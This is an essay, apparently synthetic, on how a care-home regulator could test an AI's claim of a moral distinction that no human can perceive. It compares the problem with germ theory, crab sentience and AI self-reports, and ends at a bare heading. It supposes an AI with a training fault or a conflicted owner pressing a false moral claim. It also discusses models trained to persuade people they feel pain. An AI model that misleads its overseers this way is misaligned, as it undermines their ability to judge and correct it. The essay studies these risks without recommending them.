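# Testing an AI's Incomprehensible Moral Distinctions Through Predictions Humans Can Evaluate

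## Testing a moral distinction that no human can draw

An AI system may learn to sort cases in a way that no human can reproduce. It groups the same cases the same way every time, but people who study them see no difference, even with the system's explanations. Such a difference is a *hidden distinction*. It becomes a problem for ethics when the AI claims that the difference matters morally, for instance that one way of running an institution wrongs the people who live in it. People normally settle such a claim by comparing the two cases, which they cannot do if the cases look the same to them. One response is to ask the AI for *evaluable consequences*, which are things that should be true if the AI is right and that people can check without grasping the distinction. Germ theory won over many doctors partly by predicting which patients would fall ill. It is much less clear whether the method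 works as well for claims about right and wrong.

### The K example

Suppose a regulator gives an AI everything on record about several hundred care homes for old people, including staff rotas, menus, medical notes, floor plans, and sound and video from the corridors. The AI sorts the homes into two groups, labelled "K" and "not-K". Inspectors visit both groups and cannot tell them apart. Staffing, cleanliness, food and complaints are the same in both. When the inspectors ask what K is, the AI produces pages of explanation that nobody can follow, and people who study them get no better at sorting new homes.

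The AI then predicts that over the coming year more residents will become depressed in the not-K homes than in the K homes. The inspectors can check this by counting cases of depression. The AI also states that not-K homes wrong their residents even where nobody fares worse, with no extra depression, poorer health or lost happiness. It is hard to see what the inspectors would count to check this.

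If the regulator believes the AI, closing or rebuilding the not-K homes would cost a great deal and uproot frail people, for reasons nobody involved could state. An AI with a fault in its training, or one whose owner had money in the K homes, could make the same claim about K as an AI that had found a real moral difference. But if the regulator dismisses the claim and the AI is right, several thousand people will go on being wronged only because the inspectors can't recognize the difference.

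General arguments for believing advanced AIs don't establish that the regulator's AI is right about moral claims like this one. *Principle of epistemic deference*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, presents the heuristic that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than human ones. The heuristic assumes that the AI's beliefs are better, which the regulator has yet to establish. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, has published a case for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. It argues that such AIs are likely to be more virtuous than people and better at making decisions. That may be true, but it is a forecast about AIs in general, and the regulator has to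 judge one claim from one AI.

### Why human concepts might not fit

An AI might draw a moral distinction that it could not teach to people, even though people have learned to see many differences they once missed. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives reasons to expect this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI. He argues that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond humans in every kind of thinking, will probably have options that no human could have imagined, and that human concepts will be "an awkward fit at best" for them. He cannot give a direct example, since any option he could describe would be one that a human had thought of. Instead, he imagines humans in the AI's position, who serve the interests of ants, as the ants conceive them, and leave memoirs.

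In one memoir, a fungus is killing the colonies, and the humans may only inform the ants, never act for them. The humans eventually convey where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease at all, and the ants die. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways that an ant would recognise. They may lead an infected ant away from its colony but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies again collapse. In a third, the humans may act without this restriction. They get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody can explain the farms to them afterwards.

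The regulator faces a small version of the same choice. It risks the fungus if it acts only on distinctions that inspectors understand, and it risks the farms if it acts on whatever the AI reports. The memoir about informing the ants hints at a middle course. An ant that can take in "food is over there" might also take in "ants that go over there die", and the colony could confirm this without any idea of a fungus. This evaluable consequence would be useful to the ants because they already have a stake in not dying, a condition that matters a good deal for K.

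Conitzer calls the ant analogy broken in several respects, and he assumes both that superintelligent AI is worth thinking about and that human brains will stay roughly as they are. He also considers the reply that AI may not get very far ahead, so that people could still have a useful say with effort and help, but he doubts it. As a sign that human understanding has limits, he notes that physicists still have little intuitive feel for quantum physics after a century. Yet they can still use it to calculate, predict and test, and ants can't do any of these things. So the chapter makes it plausible that some distinctions will stay out of human reach, but it gives much less support to the idea that humans would be as helpless with them as ants. The K example needs only the first, weaker claim, because it requires just one distinction that nobody can learn to draw.

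### Three claims, and two ways of mattering

Say the year passes and the depression figures come out as the AI predicted. At least three claims might gain something from this.

One is the *existence claim* (D), that the line between K and not-K marks a real difference in the world rather than a quirk of the software or of how clerks fill in forms. Another is the *importance claim* (M), that this difference matters morally. A difference that doesn't exist can't matter, so M can be true only if D is, and nobody should think M more probable than D. But D can be true when M is false. For example, care homes with odd street numbers really do differ from those with even ones, but nobody is worse off or more wronged because of it.

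The remaining claim is that the AI is reliable on moral questions, so that its verdicts tend to be true in other cases too. The truth of M wouldn't establish this, since the AI may have hit on K by luck, and a reliable AI could still be wrong about M. Skill at forecasting depression also seems different from skill at moral judgement, which raises an old puzzle about how anyone could identify a moral expert. Attempts to measure the moral competence of AI systems are recent. In the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a researcher recalls early language models doing so badly that even minimal competence seemed a hopeless aim, and dates the team's first proper evaluation to May 2025.

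Evidence E *confirms* a claim H, in the technical sense, when it raises the claim's probability, however slightly. In symbols, P(H | E) > P(H), where P(H | E) is the probability of H once E is known. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "confirm". A finding that raises the probability of M from 10 per cent to 11 per cent confirms M, but the regulator would be foolish to close even one home because of it. Learning that the depression figures confirm M is therefore of limited interest unless the regulator also knows how much they raise its probability and which version of M they confirm.

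A difference can matter morally in two ways. It has *derivative importance* when it matters because of its effects on something that humans already value. It has *final importance* when it matters in itself, whatever its effects. One of the AI's two statements is about derivative importance, and the other is about final importance.

The depression forecast bears on derivative importance. To draw a moral conclusion from the count, the inspectors need a *bridge principle*, a premise that links a moral claim to something observable. They can use the premise that depression is bad for the people who suffer it, so a home that needlessly causes it harms its residents. The AI does not have to supply or defend this premise. However, people already prone to depression may for some reason end up in not-K homes, in which case the homes would not be causing the difference, and turning a not-K home into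 a K home would help nobody. Whether this is so is an ordinary question about causes. If the inspectors can establish that being a K home does reduce depression, they will have good reason to prefer K homes, even if they never learn what K is. Similarly, the ants can have good reason to avoid the place where ants die without understanding what makes it deadly.

The AI's second statement, about final importance, cannot be supported in this way. The AI has said that not-K homes wrong their residents even where nobody fares worse, so by the AI's own account no measure of how residents fare will show the wrong. The statement is not absurd, though. Suppose a care worker secretly reads a resident's private letters, puts them back and never mentions it. Many people would say the worker has wronged the resident, though the resident's life goes just as it would have anyway. No survey of residents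 would support that view. People hold it because they know what reading someone's letters is and can judge the act directly. Nobody can judge K directly, so the AI's second statement lacks both of the usual kinds of support, measurable harm and direct judgement.

In a memoir late in Conitzer's chapter, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they could comprehend what humans comprehend. The council might settle on maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but Conitzer remarks that this would reflect the council's own opinion of what is good for ants more than anything in the ants' concepts. He thinks a lot depends on whether moral realism is true, that is, whether there are facts about right and wrong for a superior mind to find. If there are, a superintelligence is more likely than humans to find them, but if not, it is less clear what an AI that calls not-K homes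 wrong would be right about.

### Certainty without understanding

People may be able to verify a claim about K even though nobody can grasp K, because understanding and verification can each occur without the other. Everyone understands the statement that the number of sand grains on a certain beach was even at noon on 1 January 1900, but no one will ever verify it. Mathematics has a recent example of the opposite case, verification without understanding.

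On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the communities around Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The certification rests on four points: experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and several checking programs, some by independent contributors, accept the proof. Two of those programs have themselves been proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

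People are still working to understand the proof. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all his machine checks had passed by 21 November. A day later, the guide for human readers that he was writing with AI help had reached 265 pages. It reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proved none of them outright. On 2 December Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that still relies on one bound it does not derive. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think that mathematics loses something essential when proofs stop being intelligible and shareable. They may be right, but they grant that a machine can check a formal proof whether or not anyone finds it intelligible, so their complaint gives no reason to doubt that the Riemann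 hypothesis is true.

In the mathematical case, a certificate can come before anyone understands the result, even if no one ever does. The checker decides the claim itself, so nobody had to trust Claude or infer the Riemann hypothesis from its good record on other problems. The regulator can't hope for the same with K, because no such checker exists for M. One could write a formal language that included "wrongs its residents" and have a computer derive theorems in it, but the theorems would be only as good as the moral axioms, and people who disagreed about K would disagree about the axioms instead.

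A second disanalogy is that in mathematics, certainty without understanding of the *proof* normally depends on somebody's understanding of the *claim*. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read such certificates, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The lines look right and compile, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Noticing this takes a person who understands the statement. With K, the claim itself contains a word that no human understands. The inspectors can refer to K as "whatever the AI is tracking when it prints that label", much as a colour-blind person can speak of red by relying on other people's use of the word. This is enough to give M a meaning, but it does not let anyone check M for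 a mistake like the one about zero.

Xena also describes a case closer to the regulator's. The company Axiom has announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose formal statement depends on some 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. By far the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof goes through. This evidence is indirect but good, because a wrong definition would very probably have made the theorem false and the proof impossible. The corresponding question for K is whether any of the AI's predictions would have turned out wrong if M were false. It is difficult to see why the depression forecast or the claim of final importance would have.

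### Ford's threshold

People can set a standard for an AI to meet even when no one can check its moral distinction directly. In *More Moral than Us*, Adam Ford proposes a "verifiable threshold", which requires that the AI's factual predictions come true, its claims be logically consistent, and its verdicts fit with stable human intuitions.

These components bear on different claims about K. The depression forecast is a factual prediction, and its success supports D and, once the question of causes is settled, derivative importance. Consistency checks can reveal errors, since an AI that condemns a home under one description and clears it under another has made a mistake somewhere. But they can't show that a judgment is correct, because a person convinced that odd street numbers wrong the residents could apply that belief consistently. Fit with human intuitions bears on the AI's moral reliability.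 If an AI saw nothing wrong with a home that beat its residents, its judgments about K would not deserve consideration. But this fit can be tested only on cases where humans have intuitions, and they have none about K. An AI could therefore pass all three tests while the step to final importance remained untested.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* describes a related scheme, which it credits to Carl Shulman and calls the Carl plan. Developers would build several superintelligences that form their beliefs by different processes, find out which does best on questions with verifiable answers, and then ask that one the unverifiable philosophical questions. The plan tests the reasoner rather than its individual claims. Forethought concedes that the right ways of reasoning may differ between the two sorts of question, but replies that the plan comes about as close to the right answers as anyone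 can get. One reader objected that this is no assurance, which is fair, since the best evidence available can still be poor. In the K example, getting the count of depressed residents right supports trusting the AI's verdict on homes where nobody fares worse only to the extent that both require the same kind of reasoning.

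## Two precedents, germs and animal pain

Germ theory is the natural precedent for testing K, because doctors who had never seen a microbe could still count deaths. But the two most famous counts, by Ignaz Semmelweis in Vienna and John Snow in London, convinced few people at first, and most doctors accepted germ theory only years later. In the same period, a theory that turned out to be false predicted cholera deaths very well.

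### Chlorine in Vienna

In the 1840s the General Hospital in Vienna trained doctors in one maternity clinic and midwives in another. Far more women died in the doctors' clinic, mostly of childbed fever, an infection that follows birth. Semmelweis, an assistant physician there, arrived at his explanation in March 1847, after a colleague was cut by a student's scalpel during an autopsy and died. The colleague's body showed much the same damage as those of the dead mothers. Doctors and students went to the delivery beds after working on corpses, while the trainee midwives took no part in autopsies. Semmelweis concluded that "cadaverous particles" on the doctors' hands caused the fever, and in mid-May he had the staff start washing their hands in chlorine.

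Anybody could check whether fewer women died, even though nobody could see the particles. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the figures from Semmelweis's published tables. Between July 1840 and October 1846, 2,117 of the 18,793 women in the doctors' clinic died, or 11.3 per cent. Between June 1847 and February 1849, when the staff were washing their hands, 122 of 6,189 died, or 2.0 per cent. In 1848, the only full calendar year of handwashing, 1.3 per cent of the women in each clinic died.

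Part of the record seems to count against Semmelweis, because the death rate in the doctors' clinic had already dropped to 4.9 per cent from November 1846 to March 1847, before anyone had washed in chlorine. Semmelweis pointed out that another physician, Breit, held the post in those months, and that Breit and his students seldom attended autopsies. Semmelweis, who dissected regularly, took over again in late March, and in April the rate was 18.3 per cent. If he was right, he had been carrying the disease to his own patients. He gave this explanation only afterwards, but it accounts for both the fall and the rise.

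Stang and colleagues also argue that the doctors' clinic may have treated sicker women. The clinics admitted women on fixed days, and healthy women who had heard of the doctors' clinic's reputation could try to avoid its days. Semmelweis recorded nothing about health on admission, so nobody can now correct for this. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, instead regard the arrangement as close to a randomised trial. The disagreement matters less for the change over time within one clinic, because it is hard to believe that a sudden change in patients caused the death rate to fall from 12.2 per cent in May 1847 to an average of 2.0 per cent from June onwards.

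The prediction came true, and the effect was large, but the theory behind it was wrong, and Semmelweis had to change it within months. In October 1847 the staff examined a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb and then examined others, who caught childbed fever and died. Because no corpse was involved, Semmelweis widened his theory to include decaying particles from living patients and had the staff wash between examinations as well. Carter (1985) recounts in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the Rise of Germ Theory* that from 1850 Semmelweis insisted that every case came from decaying animal matter. About thirty years after the chlorine trial, Louis Pasteur cultured a bacterium from the blood of a woman with the disease.

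Chlorine kills bacteria, and on Semmelweis's theory it would also destroy decaying matter, so germ theory and his theory both predict that washing hands with it will save lives. The fall in deaths strongly supported the claim they share, that hands carry something harmful that chlorine removes, but gave no reason to prefer decay to bacteria. Similarly, a correct forecast of depression could give the inspectors good grounds for thinking that K marks something real, but very little evidence about whether the AI's pages of explanation describe it correctly.

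Semmelweis's contemporaries might have done better to separate these two things. The first published results covered only the last seven months of 1847, when the outbreak around the cancer patient had raised the average to 3.04 per cent. Johann Klein, the head of the clinic, attributed the improvement to natural variation. Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, agreed and added that so little matter under a fingernail could not kill anyone. A misprint had also made the earlier months of 1847 look safer than they were, because a table gave 912 births for February when the true number was probably 312. Lynøe and colleagues suggest that doctors with a modern respect for trials would have accepted the results if Semmelweis had offered the washing as a "black box procedure", without a theory. Many doctors in Europe did adopt the washing while rejecting his reasoning, and the regulator could treat K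 the same way.

### Two water companies and a law of elevation

Snow, a London doctor, believed that people caught cholera by swallowing something from the bowels of earlier victims, but he could not show it to anyone. In parts of south London, two companies supplied water on the same streets, so neighbors could have different suppliers. In 1852 the Lambeth Company moved its intake up the Thames, beyond the reach of London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company still drew from the river at Battersea. If Snow was right, Southwark and Vauxhall's customers should have died in much greater numbers when cholera returned in 1854.

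In the first seven weeks of the epidemic, Snow traced 1,263 deaths to the 40,046 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, and 98 to the 26,107 supplied by the Lambeth Company. That is 315 deaths per 10,000 houses for Southwark and Vauxhall and 37 for Lambeth, compared with 59 in the rest of London. In the first four weeks, the two companies' rates were 71 and 5.

Snow's comparison was weaker than it looks, as the historian John Eyler explains in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies* (2001). Snow counted houses because he did not know how many people lived in them. More seriously, he did not know how many houses each company supplied in the shared streets, so he used the companies' totals for all their districts. Those districts differed in height above the river, income and housing. A reviewer, E. A. Parkes, noticed this and was unconvinced. Parkes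 also knew of people who had swallowed cholera discharges in 1832 without harm. Snow's colleagues took the water figures seriously, but they added dirty water to their list of causes without removing the others.

The figures they admired most belonged to William Farr, the statistician at the General Register Office, which recorded births and deaths. Farr held a version of the miasma theory, according to which rotting organic matter gives off particles that people breathe in. The muddy banks of the Thames would produce a great deal of this, and the air should get cleaner as one climbs away from the river. In the deaths from the epidemic of 1848–49 Farr found a formula that fits this picture:

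C = C′ × (e′ + a) / (e + a)

Here C and C′ are the cholera deaths per 10,000 people in two districts, e and e′ are the districts' average heights in feet above the Thames high-water mark, and a is a constant, 12.8. Someone who knows the death rate at one height can calculate it at any other. Starting from 174 deaths at the waterline, the rate at 100 feet should be 174 × 12.8 / 112.8, or about 20. Farr's full comparison, as Eyler gives it, was:

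| Height above high water (feet) | Deaths per 10,000 by the formula | Deaths per 10,000 recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 177 |
| 10 | 99 | 102 |
| 30 | 53 | 65 |
| 50 | 34 | 34 |
| 70 | 27 | 27 |
| 90 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 |
| 350 | 6 | 7 |

Farr had derived the formula from these same deaths, so the close fit is less impressive than a correct prediction of deaths not yet counted. But the medical officer for Liverpool reported that the law held in his city too, and the pattern appeared again when cholera returned to London. *Mortality from Cholera Influenced by Elevation*, a notice of February 1854, gave 31 deaths per 100,000 in districts below 20 feet, then 16, 11, 4 and 3 in successive 20-foot bands above that, with Marylebone as the one exception. A year later, *Results of the Cholera in 1854* remarked that an insurer could have set premiums for the new epidemic using figures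 from the old one. To insure £1,000, people below 20 feet would have paid £12, and people above 100 feet £2.

This was a good prediction from a false theory. Snow called the law a coincidence, though he attributed the pattern to the low districts drinking the dirtiest water. He could point to places where height and water quality did not go together. Brixton, 56 feet up, lost 55 people per 10,000 in 1849, while many districts north of the river at less than half that height lost under a third as many. Several of the highest towns in the country, including Merthyr Tydfil, had suffered terribly. On Snow's account, Farr's law worked because height was a proxy for water quality. K could also be a proxy, perhaps for something an inspector could name if anyone thought to look for it.

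Dana Tulodziecki's *Against Selective Realism(s)* (2017) uses the miasma theory against philosophers who hold that when a discarded theory predicted well, the parts responsible for its success survived into later science. This challenges a reply that a defender of prediction might make, that the miasma theory predicted well because part of it was right. Farr's law needs three assumptions: that rotting matter gives off the cause of disease, that the cause hangs in the air, and that it travels through the air to its victims. Removing any of them removes the prediction, and germ theory kept none of them. The miasma theory had other successes. The chemist Robert Angus Smith washed air samples from around Manchester and found the most organic matter where death rates were highest, as the theory implied. Tulodziecki counts these successes as new predictions because nobody had the data when the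 theory took shape.

The miasma theory implied that deaths would fall with height, but Farr derived the curve and its constant from the death figures, and many other theories could have implied a fall. This weakens the example a little, but it still shows that a forecaster can be repeatedly right about who will die and wrong about why.

Scientists eventually separated the theories by finding a case where their predictions differed. In 1866 cholera struck east London, and Farr traced the worst of it to a single company, which had been illegally supplying water from a contaminated reservoir at Old Ford. By then he was also reading Pasteur and reports of tiny bodies in patients' discharges. He concluded that water had determined the character of the outbreak and that air had played at most a small part, though he went on using a modified elevation law. To test K in a similar way, researchers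 would find homes where K differs from its likely stand-ins and compare the AI's forecasts with the *baseline forecast*, the best prediction anyone could make without K.

### What nobody disputed

All these arguments were about causes. Klein never suggested that it was all right for mothers to die, and Parkes never suggested that cholera was harmless. When deaths in the doctors' clinic fell after the washing began, everyone involved could go directly from "washing prevents deaths" to "doctors should wash". This step relied on a bridge principle, that death from childbed fever is terrible, which was too obvious to need stating. No change in the death figures could have cast doubt on that principle. If washing had saved no one, the doctors would have given up the theory about particles but still thought the deaths were bad.

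Suppose Semmelweis had also claimed that a doctor who examines a woman without washing his hands wrongs her even if she never falls ill. The tables from Vienna could show how great a risk the doctor took. People would judge whether taking that risk wronged her from their knowledge of what he did, as with the secretly read letters.

The AI's depression forecast is like the chlorine trial. Its claim about homes where nobody fares worse is like the further claim about unwashed hands, except that nobody can say what the homes have done. A better precedent for that claim would have to involve a hidden property that itself matters morally.

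### Pain in crabs and octopuses

Felt pain is a property of this kind. If crabs feel pain, it matters in itself, but no one can observe it directly. It is hard to tell pain apart from *nociception*, the detection of harmful stimuli, which can happen without any feeling. A person who touches a hot stove pulls back before it hurts, and a crab may pull back without ever feeling pain.

In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel published experiments on hermit crabs that tried to rule this out. Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and strongly prefer some kinds to others. The experimenters put some crabs in a favourite kind of shell and others in a kind they like much less, then gave them electric shocks of increasing voltage through the shell. *A History of Pain Studies* reports that the crabs first flinched at about the same voltage in both kinds of shell, as one would expect of a reflex, but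 got out at different voltages. According to *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, a review of such experiments, crabs in the favourite shells stayed until 17.7 volts on average, while those in the poorer shells left at 14.99. In a second experiment every crab received ten shocks of the same strength, and more crabs left the poorer shells than the favourite ones.

A hermit crab without a shell is easy prey, so leaving its shell is dangerous. The argument is that a reflex should not vary with the animal's other needs, whereas these crabs seem to have weighed the shock against the value of the shell. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, later gave shore crabs shocks inside a dark shelter. The crabs were more likely to avoid the shelter afterwards when the shock had been strong and the light outside was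 dim, which suggests that they also made a trade-off, balancing the shock against their dislike of bright light.

This is good evidence against a simple reflex and weaker evidence for pain. A cleaning robot can weigh a low battery against a dirty floor, and few people think that it minds either. Researchers have therefore looked for several signs together. In 2021 the British government received a report that it had commissioned on whether octopuses, crabs and their relatives are *sentient*, meaning able to have feelings. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies and judged each group of animals by eight criteria. Four concern the nervous system and its response to drugs, and four concern behaviour. For each criterion the reviewers stated how confident they were that the animals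 met it:

| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Hermit crabs and relatives | Lobsters and crayfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptors for harmful stimuli | very high | high | high | high |
| Brain regions that combine information | very high | very high | very high | very high |
| Connections between the two | high | low | low | low |
| Painkillers or anaesthetics change responses | high | very high | low | very high |
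| Trades off harm against reward | medium | low | medium | low |
| Flexible protection of injuries | very high | very high | high | low |
| Learning beyond the simplest kinds | very high | high | low | medium |
| Values painkillers when injured | high | very low | very low | very low |

High confidence on seven criteria counted as very strong evidence of sentience, on five as strong, and on three as substantial. Octopuses met seven and true crabs five. Hermit crabs and their relatives met three, as did lobsters and crayfish. The famous shell experiments gave only medium confidence that hermit crabs meet the trade-offs criterion, so it is not one of their three. *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, an update by Schnell, Browning and colleagues that adds three years of research, up to 2024, again credits octopuses with seven of the eight criteria.

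A low score here means little evidence, and Birch and colleagues found no group that they were confident had failed a criterion. Scores can rise with study, so an animal that scientists ignore stays at the bottom of the table, whatever it feels. The reviewers had also picked animals that seemed likely candidates for sentience, and they say that jellyfish might have failed outright. The thresholds of three, five and seven are rough, and a different panel might have set them elsewhere. The reviewers use the criteria only to judge how serious a possibility sentience is, and for that purpose none of this is much of an objection.

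Nobody has checked these criteria for pain against a crab's feelings. They come from humans, who know their own pain and can talk about it, and were extended through other mammals, whose nerves and behaviour resemble human ones. Schnell and colleagues argue from consistency that if scientists accept a sign as relevant in a rat, they should accept it as relevant in an octopus. The inference gets weaker as the animals get less like people, but it starts from pain that people know directly. There is no such starting point for K, because no one has ever known directly that a home was not-K and noticed what tends to go with that. So no one can list the signs that a home is wronging its residents in the way the AI means.

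### From evidence to law

The reviewers could take it for granted that pain matters, because Parliament had already settled that question. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 protected vertebrates and let ministers extend that protection to other animals if scientific evidence satisfied them that the animals "are capable of experiencing pain or suffering". The scientists only had to determine which animals feel pain. None of the 300 studies contradicts the view that a crab's pain is unimportant, even if it hurts as much as a person's.

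The reviewers recommended protecting both groups. The government announced the extension in November 2021, according to LSE, where the lead reviewer, Jonathan Birch, worked. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and decapods, such as crabs and lobsters. It sets up a committee to report on whether government policy takes proper account of the welfare of sentient animals, but does not itself ban any way of catching or killing them.

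No one had proved that crabs feel pain, but the reviewers took a precautionary approach and wanted action before proof. They also wanted the action to be proportionate to the likely harm and to what people can reasonably do about it. They recommended bans on selling live crabs to untrained buyers and on boiling lobsters alive without stunning them first, the latter only where a more humane method is available. They knew of no humane way to slaughter octopuses and squid at sea that was workable on a large scale, so they asked for codes of practice and more research instead of a ban.

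The regulator could handle the depression forecast in this spirit. If a builder can make a new home K or not-K at the same price, the regulator might as well require K while the evidence is still coming in, and leave existing homes alone. A proportionate response to the AI's other statement is much harder to work out. People have at least some idea of how bad it is to be boiled alive, so they can discount that harm for the chance that a crab feels nothing, and compare it with the cost of a stunning machine. If a wrong leaves no one worse off and nobody can describe it, they can weigh the cost of preventing it only against the AI's word that it is serious.

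LSE describes viewers who had thought of the octopus mainly as a delicacy and felt more sympathy for it after seeing a film. What they saw led them to apply to the octopus a concern they already had for other creatures, so their change of view doesn't show that evidence can teach people what matters. The inspectors differ from these viewers because they have already watched the care homes and noticed nothing.

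### Systems trained on human text

In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that one of the company's language models might have feelings, based on what it had written to him. In an essay in YFile (2023), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discuss what evidence could support such a claim. The science of animal minds relies on many markers rather than one decisive test, and they find that these markers do not transfer easily to an AI. A crab that guards a wounded claw has had no chance to learn from people how a creature in pain behaves. But a language model is trained on text full of people describing their pain, pleading for it to stop and explaining what they would give up to avoid it, so it can produce the same words whether or not it feels anything.

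This is the *gaming problem*. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* says a system may show the markers either because it is sentient or because it has learned how to persuade people that it is. Nobody needs to have planned the persuasion, since training that rewards human-like text will also reward human-like talk of pain. So a marker that is good evidence of sentience in a crab may be almost no evidence in a language model, because we would expect to see it whether or not the model is sentient.

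Researchers have tried to get round this by watching what models choose instead of what they say about themselves. Scientific American reports a study, co-written by Birch and modelled on the hermit crab experiments, that gave language models a task involving points, pain and pleasure. A model that gave up points to avoid a penalty described as painful would be doing something like a crab leaving a good shell. But Birch points out that these systems have no behaviour in the ordinary sense, since there is no animal to observe, only text. The training text also contains many examples of people giving up money or pleasure to avoid pain, so a model that makes a similar trade-off could be copying them.

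Birch's preferred remedy is to look at how a system is built, because nothing a system says can change its architecture. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a reply to a later essay of his, agrees that tests for consciousness should include architectural signs. But this approach requires knowing which architectures go with feeling, and the scientific theories of consciousness differ on that.

The gaming problem affects the two halves of the K example very differently. The residents' depression does not come from the AI's training text, and inspectors can count the depressed residents without reading anything the AI has written. But human writing contains a vast amount of moral argument, including many stories of a reformer who saw an injustice that everybody else had missed. An AI trained on it could easily claim with conviction that not-K homes wrong their residents, and defend the claim against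 objections, without having detected any wrong.

### Asking the system about itself

We usually find out whether something hurts a person by asking. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Ethan Perez and Robert Long (2023) propose a way to make this possible with AI systems. They accept that what current models say about their inner states is worthless as evidence. It may echo the training text, or it may reflect the preferences of the people who rated the model's answers, who can reward a model for claiming feelings or for denying them. Perez and Long propose training models on questions about themselves to which the developers know the answers. For example, earlier researchers trained a model to state how likely it was to get a question right, which anyone can check against its score. If a model learns to answer many such questions by drawing on its own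 internal states, the ability might extend to questions about pain and desire, where developers don't know the answers.

They add several safeguards. Developers would keep human talk about consciousness from shaping the answers, for example by filtering the training text. They would check whether a model gives consistent reports across contexts and sticks to them under pressure to change them, and whether similar models agree. They would also look inside the model for a state that could plausibly be causing the reports.

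Like the Carl plan, the proposal assumes that success on checkable questions will carry over to uncheckable ones. Suppose a model reports its own confidence accurately and then reports that it is in pain. Perez and Long think a model that can apply a concept such as uncertainty to itself could probably do the same with pain. They may be right, but if the ability did not carry over, the answers would look the same, and there is no answer key to reveal the failure. A model might also derive its answer from philosophy papers about AI rather than from introspection. Perez and Long say they are not confident that the method can be made to work, and that it could not provide evidence to someone who believes that only living things can be conscious.

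The later work on trade-offs grew out of distrust of self-reports. Scientific American describes earlier studies that relied on them as dubious because, as Perez and Long had argued, a model may just reproduce what people say. The study with points and pain tried to avoid self-reports, but as an approach to sentience it faces the gaming problem in another form. This research has therefore not yet given the regulator a method to borrow. The regulator could use one like it, because an AI's statement that it has detected a moral wrong is also a report of something nobody else can observe.

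### Where K fits

The AI's forecast of depression resembles the germ precedents. The inspectors could act on it without believing the AI's explanation, much as doctors in Vienna could wash their hands without believing in the particles. But they should remember that Farr's numbers were accurate even though his explanation was wrong, so accurate numbers from the AI wouldn't show that its account of K is true.

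The animal precedent would fit if the AI had said that residents of not-K homes suffer in some way that they never show or mention. The inspectors would then know what to look for, already agree that it mattered, and be able to start collecting markers as Birch and his colleagues did. But the AI says that not-K homes wrong their residents even where nobody fares worse, and a resident who suffers in secret does fare worse. The regulator therefore lacks both the recognised harm that Semmelweis could count and the familiar property that researchers could look for in crabs. It has a report from a system trained on human moral writing, so its position is closest to that of Lemoine reading the words on his screen.

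## Which predictions make a fair test

To test an AI's claim fairly, a regulator needs a prediction that people can score without the AI's help and that would probably fail if the claim were false. Predicting that some residents of not-K homes will be unhappy next year shows nothing, because some residents of every home will be. The depression forecast is a fair test of D because it would probably fail if K were a quirk of the software. But it doesn't test the AI's claim about homes where nobody fares worse, since it is just as likely to come true whether or not those homes wrong anyone.

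### What the AI could predict

Evaluable consequences fall into four kinds, and they bear on D and M differently.

| Kind of consequence | Example | Bearing on D | Bearing on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| An effect on something people value | More residents of not-K homes will become depressed | Direct | Derivative importance only, and only if the homes cause the difference |
| An effect on something people do not value | Residents of not-K homes will more often hang their coats on the left-hand peg | Direct | None |
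| A moral verdict on a case people can grasp | A home that secretly opens residents' letters wrongs them | Little | Indirect, through the AI's reliability as a judge |
| A forecast of what people will come to think | Inspectors who study the AI's explanations for a month will agree with it about K | Little | Depends on what makes them agree |

The prediction about coats may test D better than the depression forecast does, even though it looks silly. A corridor camera can record thousands of coats in a week, while depression develops slowly and doctors disagree about who has it. Knowing a lot about care homes also doesn't help anyone guess which peg residents will use. If the two groups of homes differed in this way all year, K would almost certainly mark a real difference. That wouldn't bear on M, because nobody minds which peg a coat hangs on.

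Predictions about effects can't test whether something matters for its own sake. That leaves moral verdicts and forecasts of opinion. Moral verdicts test the judge more than the claim. An AI can do a lot to make a forecast of opinion come true, although a forecast such as "you will come to agree that this is wrong" is at least about the right subject.

### A year of matched pairs

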